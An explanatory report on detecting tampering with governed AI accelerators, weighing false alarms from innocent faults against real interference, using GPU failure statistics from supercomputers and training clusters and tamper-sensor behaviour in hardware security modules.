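# False alarms and innocent faults in detecting tampering with AI accelerators

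## What counts as tampering, and why innocent faults matter

AI accelerators are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia designs most of them. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of these chips, and only a few firms can make them, so governments and researchers have proposed to regulate AI partly by checking who holds the chips and how they use them. Such checks give some people a reason to interfere with the hardware, so the proposals include ways to detect interference, such as seals, sensors, cameras, identity checks and visits by inspectors, all of which also pick up ordinary breakdowns.

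Suppose an accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure in a data centre and sends an hourly "all OK" message to an inspectorate, the body that checks whether the data centre follows the rules. One night the enclosure reports a breach, and then the messages stop. A cooling fan may have failed, and the rising temperature may have tripped a sensor that treats sudden heat as a possible attack, then shut the chip down. A technician may have opened the lid to replace a part and forgotten to log the repair. Or somebody may have opened the enclosure to alter the chip. All three cases look alike to the inspectorate, which receives a breach report and then no further messages.

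A governed accelerator is an AI chip or board whose possession or use is subject to rules that someone checks. The rules might keep it out of certain countries, cap the computation that goes into any one model, or require a licence that expires. The operator is the company or state that runs the accelerators and is responsible for them. The inspectorate checks that the rules are followed, and may be a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. An anomaly is an observation that tampering could explain and that nobody has yet explained another way. For example, a breach report caused by a broken fan is an anomaly until someone finds the fault.

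### Tampering and what it is for

Tampering is deliberate interference with a governed accelerator, its enclosure or its monitoring equipment, with the aim of changing what the chip can do or hiding what it has done. Under this definition, a technician who opens an enclosure without authorisation to replace a fan has broken a procedure but hasn't tampered. Inspectors therefore have to judge intent, which no seal or sensor measures. Treating every unauthorised opening as tampering would be much easier to establish, because inspectors would only need to check whether the seal was intact, but it would count repairs as violations. Moving an intact chip to a forbidden country, known in export control as diversion, is a separate offence. It leaves some of the same signs, and these can also have innocent causes. For example, a chip missing from an inventory may have been smuggled out or misplaced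 by a warehouse clerk.

What a party gains from tampering depends on who it is. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for the British research agency ARIA, describes four situations. A company under domestic regulation might want to train a model beyond a legal limit, and would probably tell only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. A state under a treaty might want to do the same, with hundreds of specialists available. A state that has decided to openly abandon a treaty wants to free its accelerators of all restrictions. A thief, perhaps a rogue employee, wants data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Here the operator is the victim, so the alarm helps it.

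Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data, but might have to modify thousands or millions to escape a licensing rule. An inspectorate concerned about secret training runs can therefore accept some doubt about any single chip and look for clusters of anomalies, while one that guards model weights can't accept that doubt.

There are roughly five kinds of sign to look for:

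- a broken seal, or one that no longer matches the inspector's record of it;
- a sensor trip, for instance when the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the enclosure wall changes, which suggests that something has cut through it;
- a missing unit at a stocktake;
- a failed identity check, when a chip cannot produce a cryptographic signature with the key that only it should hold;
- odd output, such as a power draw that does not fit the declared work, or a result that another machine cannot reproduce.

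Each has dull explanations as well. Adhesive dries out, sensors drift, clerks mistype serial numbers, and chips go bad.

### Evidence of tampering, and a response to it

A tamper-evident device leaves a trace of interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-responding device acts when it senses interference, for example by erasing its keys or shutting down. The choice between them matters a good deal for false alarms, and the designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, have made the fullest argument about it for AI chips. A flexHEG is a proposed addition to an accelerator that combines a small processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that protects both from physical attack.

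Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, that is, for showing what an operator's accelerators have been doing. A company or state that accepts checks while cheating in secret wants above all to stay undiscovered; if it were willing to break the rules openly, it would have no use for the checks. A trace that an inspector finds weeks later still exposes the cheating, so the enclosure does not have to respond at the moment of the break-in. Petrie and Aarne limit this argument to cases where inspectors can reach the chips and where misuse does no great harm in the meantime. Some tampering can go undetected, because their aim is that nobody should be able to tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

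Enforcement requires more than evidence of tampering, because the chip must keep to the rules whatever its owner later decides. The owner may become an open adversary. A state could leave the treaty, expel the inspectors and order its engineers to remove the restrictions. Broken seals would not deter a state that is no longer hiding its violations, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can get past the rule-checking logic or extract its secret keys. The methods that Petrie and Aarne list include a capacitor that discharges into the chip, one-time electrical links that leave it inoperable, and a reactive material that burns out critical parts.

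If the enclosure in the opening example is tamper-evident, someone has to visit when the fan fails, but if it is tamper-responding, the operator may permanently lose a working accelerator. An intermediate design derives the chip's secret key from physical quirks of the enclosure, so that damage to the wall spoils the key and the chip can no longer sign certificates. This design needs no battery, but ordinary wear that distorted the wall would presumably spoil the key too.

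Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals include infrequent false positives, in both tamper detection and rule-checking, and minimal harm to the hardware's reliability. They don't put a number on "infrequent". They also point out that a larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is probably quicker to design, but that with more accelerators inside, one is more likely to need a repair, and for security nobody should open the enclosure once it is closed. Spare accelerators inside could replace a few that fail.

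Neither type is ready for this use. Tamper-responding enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors, and in 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because up to 1,200 watts of heat must escape through the protective layer. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They estimate that it would take two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing methods into a tamper-evident version that data centres could start using within one to three years.

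### The four outcomes of a check

A check on an accelerator may or may not raise an alarm, and tampering may or may not have taken place. Each of the four possible outcomes has drawbacks for both sides.

| Outcome | Cost to the inspectorate | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm: tampering, and an alarm | An investigation, then a legal or diplomatic dispute over the finding | Penalties if it was responsible; if an outsider was, possible loss of data |
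| False alarm: an alarm, but no tampering | Staff time, and a little credibility | Downtime, an intrusive visit, perhaps a dead chip |
| Miss: tampering, but no alarm | The rule fails and nobody knows | Nothing for a cheat; a victim of theft does not learn of it |
| Correct silence: no tampering, no alarm | Seals, sensors and routine visits | Its share of the equipment, and limits on how it may do repairs |

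The inspectorate cannot see which row it is in. It sees only whether there was an alarm and has to infer the cause. The operator may know that a fan failed, but it has to persuade inspectors who have good professional reasons not to take its word, since an operator that had tampered would also blame the fan.

The absence of an alarm is ambiguous too, since a dead sensor raises none. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal and that somebody should investigate any that fails to send it on schedule. This prevents misses caused by dead sensors but adds false alarms, because power cuts and network faults also interrupt the signal. Most ways of making a check more sensitive involve a similar trade-off.

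The trade-off depends on two rates. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an untampered item raises an alarm in a stated period. The base rate is how common tampering is among all the items, whether or not they raise an alarm. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms across a large number of chips.

A data centre with 100,000 governed accelerators and a false-alarm rate of one per 100,000 chip-days would produce about one false tamper alarm a day, or 365 a year, even if nobody did anything wrong. A chip-day is one chip monitored for one day. Both the site and the rate are invented, and real figures could be much better or much worse. This rate would be very good for a single accelerator, which would run for about 274 years between false alarms, but the whole site accumulates 100,000 chip-days every day.

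With tamper-evident enclosures, someone would have to investigate those 365 cases a year. With enclosures that destroy the chip, the site would lose 365 accelerators a year, which is 0.365% of its total, or about 1.5% over an assumed four years of service. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a significant burden on an AI developer would be a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, or 5% where regulation demands it. So even a rate that looks excellent for one chip would use up much of that 1–2%, before counting downtime or the price of the enclosures.

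### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

International agreements that would put AI chips under inspection exist only as proposals. The nearest thing to law is an American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which members introduced in May 2025 mainly to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The stated aims of its original text include protection from those who would "access, divert, or tamper with" such chips. According to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill in its first form, licensed exporters would also have to report credible diversion or tampering. They would have to decide which anomalies are credible enough to report, with no agreed method for doing so.

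The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since approved a substitute text, by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism". It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are one of about four options from which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards, because an operator with warning can remove the evidence first. This argument is sound for diversion but weaker for tampering that leaves a lasting trace, provided that the chip is still there to examine. A June 2026 version of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026)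 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of illegal diversion.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

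On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips a customer has and where they are for Commerce Department audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), nor has it given a starting date or said how it will check location (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

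Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. A software agent on each server reads operating data and passes it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chip, the agent can also confirm cryptographically that components are genuine and their configuration is intact. According to Nvidia, the service flags anomalies based on errors, or on power and temperature readings that cross a threshold. To an engineer, such an anomaly means a part needs replacing, but an auditor could read the same data as a sign of tampering. The software is also very different from a sealed enclosure. In December 2025, when the service was still optional, Nvidia stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

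The latest news is from early December, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the Chip Security Act needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, and the final text was not public. Eastland wrote that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad. Either measure would show whether a chip is where it should be, without requiring anyone to examine it for interference.

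As far as public sources show, no government or international body yet runs a tamper inspection program for AI chips, and there are no alarm statistics to replace the invented rate at the example site. But operators of large clusters do have records of how often their accelerators break down without anyone touching them.

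## Measuring how often accelerators fail on their own

To judge whether 365 breach reports a year is a lot, an inspectorate needs to know how often accelerators fail when nobody has tampered with them. This baseline is the rate of innocent faults per accelerator, sorted by the trace each fault leaves. Operators already have most of the data. The driver, the software through which a server controls its accelerators, logs a numbered code when it detects a fault, and the scheduler that assigns work records which jobs died and when. Researchers use these logs to calculate the mean time between errors (MTBE), which is the hours of operation divided by the number of errors. They do this to keep expensive machines busy, so they have had no reason to separate faults that look like tampering from faults that don't, and an inspectorate would have to do that itself.

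### A supercomputer's error log

Delta is a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that serves researchers across the United States. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 of its Nvidia A100 accelerators for 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s for 146 days, with both periods ending in March 2025. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI accelerator.) They searched the logs for error codes that usually require an engineer's attention. If one chip repeated the same message within five seconds, they counted it once, because a single fault can log the same message many times.

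The A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, or one every 1.4 hours across the machine. The H100s produced 1,821, or one every 1.9 hours. Those intervals depend on how many chips Delta has. Per accelerator, errors averaged one every 27 days for the A100 and one every 49 days for the H100.

More than half of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors came from the memory management unit, the circuit that translates the memory addresses a program asks for. Either a hardware fault or a bug in the user's code can cause these errors. An inspectorate that included them in its baseline would be counting programming mistakes by the university's users along with faults in its chips.

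Faults that make an accelerator stop responding matter more for tamper detection. On the A100, the main cause was the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the accelerator that takes over some of the driver's work. It failed 3,857 times, and 99% of the failures came without an earlier error as a warning. In 99% of cases, the error either recurred or left the accelerator unusable until someone reset it or restarted the server. In October 2022, a GSP on one Delta server stopped responding, the job on that chip failed within the same second, and the server did not restart until the next morning. If that accelerator had been required to send an inspectorate an hourly "all OK", it would presumably have missed about 24 in a row.

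Firmware bugs and demanding workloads can cause GSP failures, and Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the GSP off where stability matters more than speed. The H100s had only three GSP errors, a low count that Cui and colleagues attribute to driver upgrades and the H100's closer integration with the server's main processor.

Memory, by contrast, was less reliable on the H100 than on the A100. Both generations protect their memory with an error-correcting code, which repairs a single flipped bit and detects two. An A100 ran for an average of 283,271 hours between errors that the code could not correct, and an H100 for 88,768. Most of the difference comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory, since the gap per gigabyte is only 24%. After an uncorrectable error, the accelerator replaces the bad row of memory with a spare, but both generations have 512 spares. The repair failed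 for eight of the 24 uncorrectable errors on the H100s and none of the 34 on the A100s.

Two rarer faults in the Delta records look more like tampering than any of these. In ten cases, an A100 "fell off the bus", which means that the server could no longer reach it. The usual cause is a loose connection, or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling. Software that takes inventory remotely would find the accelerator missing. A100 servers also locked up 27 times and H100 servers nine times. In a lockup, the driver may freeze before it can log a cause. Cui and colleagues rightly call these negligible for their purposes, at under 0.5% of the errors. An inspectorate might care about them more than all the rest, because several accelerators stop responding at once and the log may not show why.

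### Replacements and spares

Few of these faults destroy an accelerator. Delta's engineers replaced four A100s in 895 days, all because they would not start, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year, though both rates are based on very small counts.

An engineer can often reset an accelerator remotely without breaking the enclosure's seal, but replacing a board means opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would seal spares inside a larger enclosure. Few spares could be enough, since at Delta's replacement rates a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would lose one or two over four years. This estimate leaves out fans, power supplies and cables, which also fail and which somebody has to reach.

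Keeping a large job running takes many more spares than that. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training job that needed all 608 H100s at once. If each failure took 2.2 hours to clear, as on Delta, the job needed 31 extra accelerators, or 5%, to be available 99.9% of the time. If recovery took five minutes, 2% was enough. At the example site, 5% would be 5,000 accelerators that are powered on, governed, and idle until something else breaks. Spares would also regularly swap places with accelerators in use, and the stock records would have to track each swap.

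Cui and colleagues estimate server availability at 99.4% for the A100 and 99.3% for the H100, cautiously assuming that every critical error takes a server down. That would leave 600 to 700 of the example site's 100,000 accelerators unavailable at any time. Their count of downtime, 5,700 server-hours, is closer to 0.2% of the total, which would mean about 200 unavailable accelerators. Either way, an inspectorate could not expect all 100,000 to report every hour.

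### Training clusters

About three-quarters of the jobs on Delta use a single GPU. Companies training large models connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and one failure can stop them all. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes such a cluster, with 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators in 63 servers, on which the Korean company Upstage trained a language model with 102 billion parameters. Over 55 days the operators recorded 17 failures, or about one every three days. Five were faults in NVLink, the connection between accelerators in a server. Two were memory errors, two were accelerators that fell off the bus, two were unreachable servers, one was a GSP failure, and five were miscellaneous problems such as poor performance.

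The faults were concentrated in a few servers. Operators commonly leave a faulty server out of the next job, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions over 73 days. Two of the three were still running, but slowly, a condition that often produces no error code. Innocent faults also cluster across accelerators. On Delta, 42% of NVLink errors on the A100s affected two or more at once. This complicates the idea that an inspectorate can accept doubt about single chips and look for clusters of anomalies. Three faulty servers in an otherwise good row could be the result of a bad batch, a bad cable or tampering.

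The mix of faults also varies by operator. In ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, 38.9% of failures were memory errors. Only 1.7% were NVLink errors, compared with 29% at the Korean site. Lablup attributes the gap to differences in monitoring, observation period and job size. ByteDance's system tracks general measurements such as network throughput, while the Korean team relied mainly on the driver's codes, which don't cover faults in network cards or optical cables.

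The best-known figure for the H100 generation comes from Meta's 2024 account of how it trained Llama 3. The company had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 accelerators, and hardware caused most of them. Lablup repeats this count, along with an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Scaling Meta's rate of 7.8 interruptions a day up to 100,000 accelerators gives 47 a day, which is also one every 30 minutes. The estimate is therefore credible for the H100 generation, but it may be Meta's figure scaled up rather than independent evidence.

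### From mean time between errors to events a day

A site's expected daily workload, in errors, is its number of accelerators times 24 hours, divided by the MTBE of one accelerator in hours. The example site runs for 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. At the H100 rate of one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 hours, that comes to 2,400,000 ÷ 88,768, or about 27 errors a day.

The most common mistake here would be to use the wrong MTBE. Delta's A100s have an MTBE of 1.4 hours across the whole machine, 154 hours per server and 649 hours per accelerator. Someone who used the per-server figure for a single accelerator would expect about four times too many faults.

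The table below applies the conversion to the counts above.

| Event | Observed | Chip-days per event | Events a day at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any critical error, A100 (Cui and colleagues) | 14,821 | 27 | 3,700 |
| Any critical error, H100 (Cui and colleagues) | 1,821 | 49 | 2,050 |
| GSP failure, A100 (Cui and colleagues) | 3,857 | 104 | 960 |
| GSP failure, H100 (Cui and colleagues) | 3 | 29,600 | 3 |
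| Uncorrectable memory error, A100 (Cui and colleagues) | 34 | 11,800 | 8 |
| Uncorrectable memory error, H100 (Cui and colleagues) | 24 | 3,700 | 27 |
| Failure in a training cluster, B200 (Lablup) | 17 | 1,630 | 61 |
| Interruption of training, H100 (Meta, as Lablup reports it) | 419 | 2,110 | 47 |
| Accelerator replaced, A100 (Cui and colleagues) | 4 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Accelerator replaced, H100 (Cui and colleagues) | 2 | 44,400 | 2 |
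| False tamper alarm (invented) | none | 100,000 | 1 |

The last column runs from one a day to thousands, mostly because of how a fault is defined. The invented false-alarm rate happens to equal the rate at which Delta replaced A100s. If every replacement broke a seal and nobody told the inspectorate in advance, replacements alone would produce the site's full allowance of one alarm a day at the A100 rate, and twice that at the H100 rate. If 47 to 61 faults a day are serious enough to stop a training run, the site stays within its allowance only if no more than about one in 50 of them sets off the tamper detection. That might be achievable, but designers would have to show that their equipment can tell a crashed accelerator from an opened one.

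Some of these averages are imprecise because they rest on few events. Four replacements are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 a day at the example site, and two are compatible with 0.3 to 8. Delta's H100s never fell off the bus, but they were observed for so few chip-days that the true rate could still be about three such events a day at the example site. Daily counts also vary around even a well-measured average. If faults were independent, a site averaging 27 memory errors a day would see about 17 to 37 on most days. Real faults arrive in bursts, and the hourly error rate on Delta's A100s had a standard deviation more than ten times its mean, so an inspectorate should expect some weeks with few errors and others with alarmingly many.

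### Silent data corruption

None of these counts includes silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, because they all start from something a machine or an operator noticed. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dixit and colleagues that documented such corruption across a fleet of machines, in errors that ordinary detection missed.

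Silent computation errors usually have a physical cause. Error-correcting codes protect an accelerator's memory and caches, but much of its arithmetic circuitry has no comparable check. A manufacturing defect or wear can make a circuit return a wrong result for certain inputs, perhaps only at a certain temperature or clock speed. A stray particle can also flip a bit once without lasting damage. In either case, the accelerator keeps running, reports no error and passes the wrong result to the next step.

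Operators look for these defects by running calculations whose answers they already know. They can take a server out of service and test it thoroughly, but this is expensive, so they test each server rarely. They can also run short tests between jobs or alongside them, which covers the fleet often but examines each circuit less closely. Or they can run the same work on two machines and compare the results, which catches errors in the real workload but doubles the computation. A defect that depends on temperature or on particular data can go undetected in any of these tests, so a pass makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

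Silent data corruption is a problem for an inspectorate that checks an operator's declared work by recomputing part of it. If the results differ, the operator may have run something other than what it declared, or a machine on either side may be faulty. Even healthy accelerators can produce results that differ in the last digits, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so the check must allow for small differences.

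Large jobs make the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one accelerator in 10,000 had an undetected defect. The example site would have about ten of them, and a training run across 10,000 of its accelerators would include at least one about 63% of the time. A single wrong number can spread to every machine in the run when they exchange results. Recomputing a small piece of work on one accelerator keeps the exposure low and makes it easy to follow up by repeating the known-answer test on the suspect chip. A lasting defect will often cause errors again, even on work unrelated to the declared job. The errors won't recur if the cause was a particle strike or the chip was never faulty. Any further diagnosis requires a laboratory.

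### Firmware, cooling and power

Accelerators depend on equipment that has faults of its own, and some of that equipment also produces the readings an inspectorate would look at. Kulkarni and colleagues, three of whom work at Meta, analysed 72,550 repair tickets, about 50 a day, from four years of one AI training platform at a large cloud-scale operator. Working out a failure rate from these tickets would require the number of accelerators, since 50 a day would be terrible for a thousand and excellent for a million. The tickets are more useful for showing how faults spread. In 49% of them, the fault crossed from one layer of the system to another, for example from hardware to the firmware that monitors it, or from that firmware to the software that orders repairs.

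Tickets confined to one layer took 5.5 days to resolve on average, while the 528 that touched all four layers (hardware, firmware, management software and the system that schedules repairs) took 36.5 days. An honest operator may therefore need more than a month to find out why a machine misbehaved, and would be unable to explain the fault to an inspectorate that asked within a week.

Kulkarni and colleagues also injected four faults into a newer platform to test its monitoring. In the first test, a simulated coolant leak and an overheating accelerator, which often occur together on a liquid-cooled machine, led to two separate events and two recommendations for urgent repair. In the second, corrupted firmware in a server's management controller falsely reported a critical temperature, and the monitoring software did not check the report against live readings. In the third, a circuit board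 fault made several sensors stop reporting, but the health check raised no alert because it looked only at sensors that were giving readings. In the fourth, a network card had too few errors for its firmware to log, though a separate check on trends caught them.

If tamper sensors fed into monitoring like this, one leak would look like two incidents, a firmware bug like a heat attack, and a failed board like someone disconnecting the sensors. To avoid counting the leak twice, operators can first group alarms by probable cause, much as the Delta researchers merged repeated log lines.

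Power and network faults need the same treatment on a larger scale. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta that covered 855 days from January 2022, lists eight outages of the whole system, none caused by a GPU. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that made the power supply fluctuate. A similar outage at the example site could stop messages from 100,000 accelerators in the same minute. If each missed message counted as a false alarm, that would equal more than 270 years of false alarms at one a day. Counting by cause gives a single event, which the local grid company or weather service can help to confirm.

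### Which fault resembles which sign

The table lists each fault with the sign of tampering it could be mistaken for and the kind of record that would help tell the two apart.

| Innocent fault | Sign of tampering that it resembles | Evidence that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GSP stops responding | Missed "all OK" message, or failed identity check | A timeout code in the driver's log; the same chip answers after a reset |
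| Accelerator falls off the bus | Missing unit in a remote stocktake | The same serial number returns once an engineer reseats the board |
| Server locks up | Several accelerators silent at once, with no logged cause | All the silent accelerators share one server and return when it restarts |
| Uncorrectable memory error | Abrupt stop, then a missing unit if someone replaces the board | Memory errors and attempted repairs in the log before the swap |
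| NVLink fault | Interrupted work, or output that does not fit the declared job | Connected accelerators log errors within a fraction of a second |
| Slow accelerator or server | Power draw or speed that does not fit the declared work | The same server is slow across unrelated jobs |
| Silent data corruption | Result that another machine cannot reproduce | The same chip fails known-answer tests |
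| Coolant leak or failed fan | Sensor trip caused by sudden heat | Neighbouring equipment warms up too |
| Corrupted controller firmware | Sensor trip with no visible cause | Live readings contradict the controller's report |
| Power or network outage | Mass silence | Ordinary equipment on the same supply or network fails at the same moment |
| Board replacement | Broken seal and an unfamiliar serial number | A repair ticket opened before the seal broke, and the old board |

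Faults inside the tamper sensors and seals themselves are a separate matter. So is the reconciliation of replaced boards with the stock records.

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from the operator. Evidence is stronger if it existed before the anomaly or comes from a source the operator doesn't control.

### Why the figures travel badly

A baseline from one generation of accelerator can be badly wrong for the next. An inspectorate that used failure rates from Delta's A100s to predict those of Delta's H100s would have expected nearly 300 times as many GSP failures as occurred, and only about a third of the memory errors. NVLink faults were the largest category in the B200 cluster, which is one generation newer, while Delta's H100s had logged none. Baselines may also differ between versions of the same chip. Delta's H100s are packaged with an Nvidia CPU, and Cui and colleagues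 warn that H100s sold separately may behave differently.

Failure rates depend just as much on a system's age. While engineers were still testing Delta and replacing weak parts, the system logged an error every 0.15 hours, roughly ten times the later rate. Reliability engineers call this infant mortality, the first part of a "bathtub" curve in which failures fall, stay level for years, and rise again when parts wear out. A new site should therefore produce many more anomalies than an old one, in the same months when inspectors are installing their equipment and learning how it behaves. The H100 and B200 records each cover less than six months of operation, too short a period to show how often the chips fail in their fourth year.

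A firmware update can suddenly change the measured fault rate, either by removing a class of fault or by no longer reporting it. Cui and colleagues found no NVLink errors on the H100s and confirmed that the links worked. They listed better hardware, better drivers and changes in how the driver logs errors as possible reasons. An inspectorate that sees a type of fault vanish after an update can't tell from the log whether the fault was fixed or is just no longer reported.

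Studies of the same machine can reach different conclusions in different periods. The earlier analysis of Delta by Cui and colleagues found memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU's hardware and estimated that 5–20% spare capacity was needed. The later one, with more H100 data, found that memory was the H100's weak point and put the spare capacity needed at 5%. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), a study of 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation at three American supercomputers, argues that each site's hardware settings and workloads may bias its figures in unknown ways, and that differences in how sites record errors make fair comparison hard. Delta's accelerators stay cool, never above 49°C, and are used only about half the time, so a commercial site that runs hot around the clock could have quite different failure rates.

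An inspectorate could measure its own baseline instead, if the site is large enough. Measuring a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 events. If an event occurs once per 100,000 chip-days, the example site would record 100 of them in 100 days, but a site with 448 accelerators would need about 60 years. New accelerator designs arrive every 12 to 18 months, according to Kulkarni and colleagues, so small operators would have to pool their data or use a larger site's figures.

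When the baseline is measured on the spot, any tampering during those 100 days is counted as normal. The suppliers of the data may also have an interest in the results. Delta's records come from a university that publishes its software and data, but Lablup sells the platform whose automatic recovery its report evaluates, and a commercial operator may want its hardware to look dependable. Under inspection the incentive could reverse, because a high declared fault rate makes it easier to dismiss anomalies as ordinary faults. Inspectors would do better to collect the raw logs than a summary, and to compare operators that run the same chips at the same age on the same firmware. A failure rate far above that of an operator's peers may come from a cooling problem, and one near zero from a logging problem, but both are worth investigating.

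## Innocent causes of tamper-sensor alarms and broken seals

Tamper sensors and seals have faults too, in addition to the accelerator faults that operators already log. The best evidence about these faults comes from hardware security modules (HSMs), the small computers in which banks, payment companies and others keep cryptographic keys. HSMs have long had tamper sensors, and their makers publish manuals that explain how to avoid setting off the sensors by accident.

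### How tamper sensing works

Besides the resistance of the mesh in an enclosure's walls, a circuit can monitor the mesh's capacitance (how much charge it holds), which also changes if something damages the wall. Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that measure how their interior responds to radio waves. They suggest further sensors for voltage, temperature, the rate of temperature change, radiation and laser light, because an attacker can disturb a chip without cutting the wall. In their design, each sensor could trigger the response alone, so that an attacker couldn't disable the whole system at one point. Each added sensor is therefore another possible source of false alarms.

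HSMs have batteries so that their sensors work when the power is off. The 4769, a cryptographic card that fits inside a server, stores a device key in battery-backed memory. It signs test messages with this key to prove that it is genuine and hasn't been tampered with. IBM (2021) warns in the card's installation manual that if a sensor trips "by tampering or accident", the card erases the key and can never work again. The card meets Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, which, according to IBM, also covers attacks through environmental conditions such as voltage and temperature. A temperature sensor can't distinguish an attacker's freezer from a cold aircraft hold, so a card built this way will respond to both.

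### Heat, cold and movement

IBM allows the 4769 to be stored at 1 to 60°C and shipped at −34 to 60°C. The shipping range is presumably wider because of the packaging, which includes foam and bags of gel that slow temperature changes. IBM recommends the same packaging for a card left in a parked car, and it doesn't guarantee that a card will arrive unharmed even if the customer follows all its advice.

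Thales, another maker, sets several temperature limits for its Luna modules. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* gives these as temperatures inside the card, which can be well above room temperature. At 75°C the module issues a warning. Outside the range of −2 to 80°C, it stops and stays in reset until the temperature returns to normal, which Thales calls a soft tamper. Above 88°C or below −40°C, it goes into a hard tamper, erasing its temporary memory and recording the time and type of the event. An overheating module can therefore go from a soft tamper to a hard one by warming only eight more degrees.

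Those eight degrees would matter more for accelerators. A 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, while an AI accelerator can give off 1,200 watts and would heat up much faster if its cooling failed. Delta's accelerators never exceeded 49°C, so a limit of 88°C would have left them a wide margin. A site that runs its chips close to 80°C would have little margin, and one failed pump could trip the sensors of every accelerator on the same cooling loop.

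Cold is mainly a problem in transit. A Luna module's battery keeps its tamper detection running while the module is switched off, and the conditions that caused an alarm may be gone by the time someone turns it on. Governed accelerators with similar sensors could therefore arrive with alarms already recorded, perhaps on every unit in a pallet.

HSM makers differ on whether movement should trigger a tamper alarm. Thales (2023) lists motion as an alarm trigger for the payShield 10K, an HSM for payments, whereas Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* states that movement and vibration don't activate the tamper detection on its nShield units. A motion alarm makes sense for a box that should never move. Ignoring movement would cause fewer false alarms in a data centre, where fans constantly vibrate the racks and technicians slide servers in and out.

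### Batteries, clocks and worn sensors

Losing battery power can make an HSM erase its keys or stop working for good, even if no one has tampered with it. To change the 4769's two coin cells, a technician must take the card out of the server and power it through a USB cable. If the cable comes loose while the old cells are out, the card loses its key and can't be used again. On a Luna module, according to Thales' *Security in Operation*, an exhausted or missing battery always leads to decommissioning, which deletes the owner's keys and user roles. The owner can choose a milder response to heat or an open lid, but not to the loss of the battery.

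Entrust guarantees that its backup batteries will last at least three years, even if the unit stays in storage the whole time. If the example site had one battery per accelerator and replaced each after three years, technicians would change about 91 a day, and a mistake in one of every 1,000 changes would cause 33 false alarms a year. With one battery per sealed rack of 72 accelerators, they would change little more than one a day. Petrie and Aarne point out that the battery could sit inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery seems much better for maintenance, because technicians could replace it without breaking the enclosure.

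An ordinary power cut shouldn't trip a sensor with a good battery, but it can trip one whose battery is flat. The nShield units need their backup batteries only when mains power is off. If one battery in 1,000 at the example site had gone flat unnoticed, a site-wide outage would produce 100 false tamper alarms at about the same time, along with the 100,000 missed "all OK" messages.

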